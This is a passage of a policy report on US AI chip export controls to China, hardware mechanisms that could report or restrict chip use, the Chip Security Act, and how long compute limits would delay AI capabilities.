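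In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei had a commercial interest in saying so, because it was selling replacements for the restricted American chips, and its output since then doesn't support the claim.

The largest data centres show the difference in scale. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warned that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On this view, the controls are most valuable now, while Chinese factories are still short of memory.

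Scale would matter even more if AI systems took over much of AI research, because a company with ten times the chips could run ten times as many automated researchers. A small gap between released models could grow quickly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, puts the possibility of automated AI research at the centre of the debate about American controls.

### The argument that the controls backfired

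Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting bottleneck, because developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms and model designs. Chinese laboratories adapted to the shortage. Better memory management and synthetic training data helped DeepSeek release a strong model for far less than its American competitors charged. Smaller, cheaper models may also spread faster through an economy, which could matter more than having the best model first.

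Chatham House accepts that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have, but claims that controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is surely right, though prevention is a high standard, since a control can delay a rival without stopping it.

The controls also helped create customers for Huawei. Chinese developers that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei can learn from their complaints as Nvidia learned from American developers. Epoch AI calls this a possible "flywheel" and thinks Chinese laboratories may share more about their designs with Huawei than secretive American laboratories would share with a supplier. It also says the process has barely begun and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

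IFP, another US think tank, argues that selling American chips to China would do little to hold Huawei back. Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, because controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much Chinese factories can produce. And Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips whenever it likes by keeping American ones out.

American firms have lost sales. Nvidia's revenue from H20 chips fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold none of them in China, according to Geopolitechs. In a later annual filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. The same article reports the criticism that the policy has "already largely backfired", because giving up a market as large as China makes no strategic sense.

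But Nvidia could sell most of the capacity freed by lost sales in China to other customers, because shortages of memory and packaging have limited the supply of AI chips. Even in the quarter when H20 sales collapsed, its revenue from data-centre computing was 50% higher than a year earlier. The loss could become more serious if the shortages ended, or if a generation of Chinese programmers learned to work without CUDA.

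Frequent policy changes caused some of the damage. Chatham House complains that Washington restricted chips, relaxed the limits and then debated tightening them again, which made it hard for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to plan. It advises US-aligned countries not to depend too heavily on AI infrastructure they don't control. A steadier policy might have caused less resentment while keeping just as many chips out of China.

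### Telling the explanations apart

The three-month gap is weak evidence for either reading. Followers can use published methods and usually need less compute than the first company to reach a given level. Chinese developers could therefore stay close behind with or without a serious chip shortage, at least in the models they release.

Prices are better evidence of a chip shortage. Smugglers' customers pay up to twice the normal price for Nvidia chips, which they probably wouldn't do if Huawei's chips were an adequate substitute or if better algorithms had removed the need. Chinese companies have also rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad, though they may have had other reasons to do so, such as serving foreign customers.

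The claim that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient is harder to test. DeepSeek found ways to get more from its chips. But American developers also save money by being efficient, and they publish too little for anyone to tell whether they are less efficient than Chinese developers. They can also apply any methods DeepSeek publishes to much larger clusters.

Talent and priorities clearly matter as well as chips. Amazon has some of the largest data centres in the world, but Raschka puts its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the frontier, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot might still benefit from more chips.

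The events of 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on whether American controls were the main reason for China's turn to domestic chips. If they were, Beijing should have welcomed Nvidia's H200 when the United States allowed its sale. Instead, it left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing had told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, while American rules required them to use the H200s inside China.

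IFP seems right that in 2026 Beijing would protect Huawei even when American chips were available. But by then China had lived with four years of American restrictions, and officials who expect another ban have good reason to keep foreign chips out. Lifting a control doesn't restore the trust that existed before it, so the experiment is weak evidence of what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed controls.

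The evidence suggests that export controls have substantially limited how much AI China can run and how much research it can do. It doesn't show that they have delayed China's best models by more than a few months, and the delay could be close to zero. It also doesn't show that the controls have made China self-sufficient, since Huawei still depends on a stock of foreign memory chips that it has nearly used up.

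2027 will provide a better test, because Huawei's stockpile should be gone and data centres with large Chinese customers will need American licences from February. If Chinese models then fall further behind, chips were probably more important than the 2026 results suggest. If they keep up with less foreign compute, Chatham House's case will be much stronger.

### Slowing a rival and making AI safer

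These measures don't track whether AI has become safer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, yet it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A chip shortage did not make Z.ai add safeguards. Moonshot's removal of hacking data was a safety measure that did not depend on export controls.

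The chip shortage may encourage Chinese companies to release their models openly. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can still gain them by letting them run its model on their own machines. Chinese developers also have other reasons to publish their models, including reputation, so nobody knows how much the shortage matters. To the extent that it does lead to open release, export controls help spread models whose safeguards users can remove.

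Delay has some value for safety because it gives defenders longer to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. But defenders have to use that time, and the controls don't help them do so.

The controls also do nothing to slow the American companies at the frontier, and they may speed them up. While memory and packaging are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China usually goes to another customer, most likely an American one. That is a success if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it is worrying if the concern is what the most advanced models might do, whoever builds them, because the chips go to the companies closest to building those models.

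## Can chips report or restrict their own use?

Export controls mostly apply before a chip reaches its buyer. After that, officials often have to visit a data centre to find out whether the chip is still there, and a visit tells them little about what the chip computes. A hardware-enabled mechanism, built into the chip or server, could report or restrict the chip's use for as long as the chip works. Chip makers could soon add a basic location check to chips they already sell, but nobody has yet built a meter or licence that a determined owner couldn't break.

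### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. The message has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server that sent it. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs a moment to prepare its answer. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

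The server must also identify which chip responded. Avellar and Grunewald explain that each advanced AI chip holds its own cryptographic key. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Bangkok is only a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 5 milliseconds to rule out China. A slow answer doesn't show that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip may be on a congested network. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip has to be close enough to each of them.

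The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km) and needs only a software update. Guaranteeing that range with one server would require the chip to reply within about half a millisecond, so the server would have to be near the data centre. Export controls usually require knowing only which country the chip is in.

The servers would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a worldwide server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, drawing on the same earlier study, gives a lower figure for a network of several dozen servers.

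The method does not work until someone installs the chips and connects them to a network. If smugglers divert a shipment, the only sign is that the chips never come online, and officials will notice this only if they keep a register of expected chips. A skilled smuggler might also falsify the timing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing more servers near high-risk countries and following up odd results with an inspection. Nobody has yet tried the method against real smugglers on a large scale.

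Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. A server in Malaysia could pass every check while a Chinese company rented it. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese companies get about twice as much compute from renting abroad as from smuggling, so location checks would address the smaller of the two problems.

### Counting operations

A meter would count a chip's operations and either report the total or stop the chip at a limit. The cheapest design adapts the H100's debugging counters and adds a maximum set by a licence, but Ansari considers it the weakest design against a dishonest owner.

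James Petrie, a researcher who works on such designs, would instead scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs and keeps a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Petrie's blocks have fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

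Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attack. But even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of the chip, so lack of space is probably not the main obstacle. Engineers still have to show that the blocks are secure and that they never stop an honest customer's chip by mistake.

A regulator also can't learn much from one chip's count alone. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 10²¹ operations in a month, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 100,000 chip-months. To tell whether a developer had crossed that threshold, the regulator would need to add up the counts from every chip used to train the model, without counting any work twice.

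The total doesn't show what the chip was doing, either, since training a language model and simulating the climate can use the same number of operations. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 ordinary jobs in a large cloud, regulators would get 500 false alarms. The tests also involved users who weren't hiding anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works on users who are.

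### Licences that a chip must renew

A renewable licence would let a regulator keep control of a chip after its sale. The manufacturer builds a public key into the chip, and the regulator keeps the matching private key. To renew the licence, the regulator uses the private key to sign a message that gives that chip alone more time or operations. The chip checks the signature with the public key and, if it is valid, keeps running. If no valid licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

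Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Ten thousand H100s could pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about four weeks at full speed, but would need nearly eight years at 1%. RAND compares the idea to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to switch on extra features of an Intel processor they already own.

Renewable licences would make smuggling less profitable. Today a smuggled chip is worth as much to its user as a legal one, and officials have to find it before they can act. With renewable licences, they could disable a missing chip by not renewing its licence, and buyers would be unlikely to pay twice the normal price for a chip that might stop working in a month.

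A regulator could also combine a licence with a location check, so that a chip works only where its owner has permission to use it. Engineers call this geofencing or region locking.

But if a chip needs a licence to run, a fault at the licensing office could shut down a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's. Longer licences reduce that danger, but they also give the smuggler longer to use the chip. The regulator's private key would be extremely valuable, because a thief could use it to issue licences and whoever controlled it could withhold them. Some designs would therefore require signatures from several governments.

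### A second processor that checks the first

The most ambitious design, which Petrie and colleagues call FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a separate guarantee processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, so it can keep a reliable record of the chip's work and apply rules to it. If someone forces the enclosure open, sensors erase the secret keys inside and may permanently disable the chip.

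A guarantee processor could support more specific claims than a meter can. A developer might prove that a training run used no more than 10²⁵ operations, or that it used a particular set of data, which the processor would identify by a short mathematical fingerprint instead of a copy. The developer could also prove that something did not happen, such as a large training run in March, by accounting for everything the chips did that month.

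A regulator would receive the signed claim without seeing the model or the data. That is a large advantage over ordinary inspections, which can expose trade secrets.

Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 chip has a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the machine's owner cannot read or change a running program. In principle, a developer could run a safety test there and give a regulator a signed result. Ansari points out that Nvidia built this feature to protect cloud customers from one another, and that the current version does not cover work spread over many chips. Large models are trained on thousands of chips, but Nvidia has suggested that a later generation will remove the restriction.

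Putting the security in one enclosure makes it easier to protect than Petrie's scattered blocks, but a single flaw could defeat all of it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the extra processor would slow the chip, which matters to companies that pay billions of dollars for speed. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they accept that early versions might have to be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years.

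### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some appear at more than one level because their simple versions are closer to working than their secure ones.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers |
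| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Secure meters, guarantee processors, off-switches, hardware licences |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only after several parties sign, built-in limits on links between chips |

Ansari took the ratings from published research and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the ratings reflect expert opinion rather than tests. Almost everything in the top row works from outside the chip. Of the chip's own features, the location check is the closest to being used.

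Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. A domestic regulator can demand a cloud company's records and punish it for lying. Rival governments can't rely on each other's records in the same way, so they have a greater need for meters and guarantee processors, which don't exist yet.

One of these missing tools is proof of training. A developer would regularly save a model's parameters during training and record which data it used after each save. An inspector could then repeat a few short parts of the run and check whether the results match. Nobody has shown how to make this both secure and efficient for a leading model.

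Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms. It would then take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, wide deployment would come between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate dates from 2024. AI agents may have sped up some of the design work since then, but data centres would still have to replace their old chips.

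Governments also have limited time to require new chip features, which is easiest while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Huawei may be producing far more chips by 2030, and the United States could not make it install them. A mechanism ready in 2033 may come too late to cover much of China's supply unless Beijing agrees to it.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia said that it "cannot track products after they are sold" when discussing second-hand Jetson devices, which are small computers for robots and similar machines, according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. The claim was harder to believe of data-centre chips, because sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracked its own AI chips to protect them from theft, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported.

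In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The software can indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not say at the time whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). Avellar and Grunewald report that the location check uses delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Developers had already built a rough prototype for the H100.

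Nvidia presented the software as optional. An honest company could use it to find its own chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

A year later, Nvidia described it differently. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the company had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that no company can stop smuggling alone. He made the statement during the Megaspeed scandal, when Nvidia needed to show that it took the problem seriously.

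Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported the day before that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. If Nvidia does this, the requirement will matter more than the software, because a seller can make location reports a condition of support and future orders without waiting for a law.

### The Chip Security Act

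Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which eight members of the House introduced that May, concentrated on tracking. Before exporting a chip, companies would have to include a way to verify its location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a Senate version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

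The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Yet Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in saying this, but Huang's testimony three weeks later makes his account more believable.

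The committee's version of the bill is weaker than the debate about tracking suggests, because the Commerce Department could satisfy it without making any chip report its location. The bill gives the department up to a year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but the department may choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, adds that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a buyer might have time to prepare for them.

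By November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include three export-control bills in the defence bill. The best known, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three. It was not yet law on December 5, but if the defence bill passes in December with the committee's wording, exporters could face the new requirement by the end of 2027.

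### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried to put a control into commercial chips before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen to the calls.

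The administration promised that this would protect both privacy and public safety. Civil-liberties groups objected to the government holding everyone's keys, and companies doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones that American agencies could tap. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not examine it freely. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the part of the system that was supposed to guarantee the government's access. Hardly anyone except the government bought the telephones, and it abandoned the chip within a few years.

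In August 2025, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, cited Clipper as a warning against built-in controls. He wrote that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because criminals and hostile governments would eventually find a way to use them. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

The comparison with Clipper fits some mechanisms much better than others. Clipper gave the government access to private conversations, whereas a location check gives it a travel time and a signature but no access to the chip's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this argument for the Chip Security Act, and points out that the bill's text says it cannot be read to require features "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." A renewable licence is closer to what Reber feared, because it is designed to let someone other than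 the owner stop the chip.

Clipper also failed partly because customers had good alternatives. Buyers of AI chips have fewer, since Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. That would make controls easier to impose for now, but the controls would also give customers a strong reason to help a competitor grow.

### Security and evidence of tampering

A security feature can introduce new flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted execution environments from large, experienced companies, and a flaw in a licensing system could affect every chip that used the system. Designers can reduce the risk by publishing the design so outsiders can examine it, which the makers of Clipper did not do. Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor from open-source parts.

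Building cryptography into a chip's circuits creates another problem, because if someone breaks the code, the company may have to replace the chip rather than update software. Petrie's blocks would use elliptic-curve signatures, a common method that is not one of the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. It is unclear whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 affect this method. A chip licence meant to last ten years should probably use the newer standards, even if they take up more space on the chip.

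The owner also has physical access to the chip and can attack it in a laboratory. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough to make cheating cost companies and criminal groups more than obeying the rules, and that designers should not aim for a chip nobody can ever break into. Governments have better laboratories, but attacking chips one by one would be far too slow for a cluster of thousands. Ansari worries more about secret changes during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run.

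For governments, evidence of tampering may be enough. A country could easily break the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment, but the seals are useful because inspectors can see when they have been broken. Similarly, a damaged enclosure or a chip missing from the register would be a reason to ask the owner for an explanation.

This reply works only where inspectors can look at the chips. Two governments that had agreed to inspections could rely on it. It does much less for American export controls, because American officials won't see the signs of tampering on a chip smuggled into China, however clear they are. Against smuggling, the mechanism has to stop the chip from working or at least make it obvious that the chip is missing.

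### Privacy, abuse and foreign trust

How much a mechanism reveals depends on its design. A location check mostly reveals where a data centre is, which is seldom secret, though regular reports would also show how many chips a company was running. Detailed records of computation could reveal what a developer was building. Guarantee processors are meant to prevent this by reporting only the answer to an agreed question, but Ansari warns that more privacy generally means weaker verification.

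Abuse by governments is harder to prevent through engineering. An official who can withhold licences could use them against a political opponent, or favour large companies over smaller competitors. One remedy is to require approval from several independent bodies, so that no single government could turn off a chip. Ansari found that nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail. It would need rules for who gets a vote and what happens to the chips if a voter stops responding.

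A legal ban on kill switches offers some protection, and the Chip Security Act at least does not require them. But Congress can change the law, and customers in Brazil or India cannot vote in American elections. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works with its members' consent and cannot turn off their reactors remotely. Even Petrie and colleagues think fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

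China has already treated the idea as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Less than two months later, the regulator told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. The proposals gave Beijing a convenient reason, though it might have done this anyway because it also wanted to help Huawei.

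Optional software damages trust less than an off switch that someone else controls, but smugglers can ignore it. The best compromise may be to make location reports a condition of sale without giving anyone the power to stop the chip. A buyer could still break that condition, but officials would know from the missing reports where to investigate.

### Chips already in use

New circuits can't be added to chips that have already been made. An update could add location checks to H100s, which already have the necessary keys, but their owners would have to install it. The update would almost certainly not reach chips already smuggled into China.

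Old chips become less important as companies buy more. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia alone should sell more computing power in 2026 than the whole world had that January. If sales keep growing, a mechanism that covered only new chips could cover most of the world's compute within a few years. Growing sales also make delay more harmful, because every chip Nvidia sells before a mechanism is ready will probably remain in use for years without it.

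## How long would a limit on compute hold back capabilities?

Even a limit that nobody could evade would only delay a capability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. The newest published estimate of how fast this happens implies that a limit set at 1% of the compute a capability needs today would delay it by about five years. Other estimates imply delays of about one to ten years.

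### How better methods use up a limit

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Let *R* be the compute the capability needs today, divided by the limit. After *t* years, the capability needs *R* ÷ *g*ᵗ times the limit, so it comes within the limit when:

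*t* = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*)

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model that could help design a biological weapon would need 10²⁶ today, so *R* is 100. The cap holds for 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and for 2 years if it falls tenfold.

A much stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP would add only 2.1 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. It would also affect many more harmless models, since the European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

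The formula also needs a value for *R*, and nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce an ability that no model has shown yet. If the true figure is a tenth of what officials assume, the delay will be shorter than they expect by the same one or two years.

### How fast does the compute needed fall?

The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), written at the research organisation GovAI, is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to a study of the cost of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and half to three studies of training. Two of the training studies found that the compute needed halved every eight or nine months. The third counted only improvements that help equally at every scale and found very little progress. The estimate therefore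 mixes training and running costs, and Tadepalli calculated it to study whether AI research could accelerate itself.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress in training alone. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives only 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay the same. The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

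| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 5 years (2.3 to 11) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

The estimates differ so much partly because few developers publish their training compute. Researchers often have only a handful of models to compare, so chance has a large effect on the results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar abilities and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made more sensible comparisons of this kind and still got yearly rates from 2-fold to 400-fold. The median was about tenfold, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable."

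The researchers also measure different things. Gundlach's figure of 1.6 leaves out gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. A limit on compute doesn't stop developers from improving their data, so 1.6 is probably too low for estimating how long the limit would hold back capabilities.

The high figures may be misleading in the other direction. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, and an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But if a limit had stopped everyone from training the larger model, there would have been no abilities to copy. So a fast rate is more realistic for an ability that some model already has than for one that no model has.

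### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

By most estimates, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the compute needed to train a model to that level. According to figures that Tadepalli cites, the price has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

It would be a mistake to use those figures as the value of *g*, because the price of an answer can fall while training needs just as much compute as before. Chips get cheaper, for example, and competition forces companies to cut prices. Using the figures anyway would give a delay of between eight months and 2.1 years when *R* is 100. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributed only about threefold of that to better algorithms.

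Developers can also use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. According to Tadepalli, 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce the compute needed for each answer about tenfold. A limit on training compute would prevent developers from lowering the price this way.

Falling prices still matter to a regulator because they could let people do more with permitted models even if nobody trained a better one. If answers cost a tenth as much, a user can let a model reason for ten times as long, or run ten times as many copies of it, for the same money.

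### Would a limit slow down research?

Algorithmic progress itself uses compute, because researchers test their ideas by training models. A limit might therefore slow the progress that wears it away.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this by estimating how much compute past innovations had taken to develop and counting how many would have been possible under various caps. It concluded that neither caps alone nor American export controls were likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Consistent with this, Chinese developers have kept finding more efficient methods despite a shortage of chips.

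One weakness of this method is that developing an idea may take much less compute than testing whether it works in a leading model. Epoch AI reports that a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 said many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas are worth using, a limit on compute could slow research considerably.

How long a compute limit would hold back capabilities depends on the kind of limit. Suppose no training run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but companies keep their chips. OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at 40% of peak speed, could perform that many operations about every four hours. Its researchers could test many more ideas at the largest permitted scale than they can at today's frontier. A cap on individual runs might therefore barely slow research. A limit on chip purchases would be more effective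 because it would reduce the total compute available for experiments.

A limit could also slow progress by stopping training runs from getting bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues at larger scales, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in larger and larger runs. Those gains would stop once the runs stopped growing. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed just 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

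That would make a limit last much longer than most estimates in the table imply. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times less than a cap of 10²⁴, so the extrapolation is very uncertain. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were trying to improve large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit they might look for ways to use small runs better, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

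A lasting limit on compute would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat if people were still doing the research, but the evidence is too weak to show by how much.

### When AI does the research

AI systems are taking over some of that research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

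If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, Tadepalli's estimated five-year delay would shrink to two and a half years. At ten times the pace, it would shrink to six months. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else held it back.

It is unclear whether compute would hold back rapid AI-run research. The limited data suggest that progress could not take off if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But a cap on the size of training runs would mean that experiments did not have to keep growing, which could remove one of the obstacles to such research.

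Tadepalli simulated AI research with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Coordination could also slow progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

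Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Officials might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks this could be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, but much less feasible once AI systems can do the research themselves. Restricting research would also give governments power over what scientists may study, a much greater intrusion than counting chips.

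### Who benefits from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware. More developers can afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can get more ability out of the resources it already has (the performance effect).

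The companies with the most compute can apply a new method to the largest training runs, so they usually reach new abilities first. Smaller developers reach the same abilities later, once they require less compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest developers for new dangers and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports much of this account. It found that advances at the frontier came mainly from more training compute, while better efficiency mostly reduced the compute needed for less advanced abilities. It also found that some developers needed as much as 61 times more compute than others to reach the same ability. At Tadepalli's rate, a 61-fold advantage equals about four and a half years of progress. A limit that holds back a typical developer might therefore do little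 to stop the most efficient one.

A cap on everyone's training runs would also stop the largest companies from using their extra chips to train bigger models, so many developers might be working right at the limit. A dangerous ability could then appear at several companies within a short time, leaving less warning than when one company is clearly ahead. Export controls avoid this problem because they leave the largest American companies free to train bigger models.

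Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running one takes a small cluster. The best open-weight models, at around a terabyte, are still too big for home computers, but smaller models have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests. Those tests may overstate how well small models do in ordinary use, but the gap is still short enough to matter. A limit on training can delay the first model with a dangerous ability, but it offers much less protection once that model exists.

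Training spread over many sites also weakens any limit that depends on the size of a single site.

### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has already tried to maintain a limit on computing power while computers improved. In the 1990s it restricted exports of high-performance computers, partly because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons. It measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.

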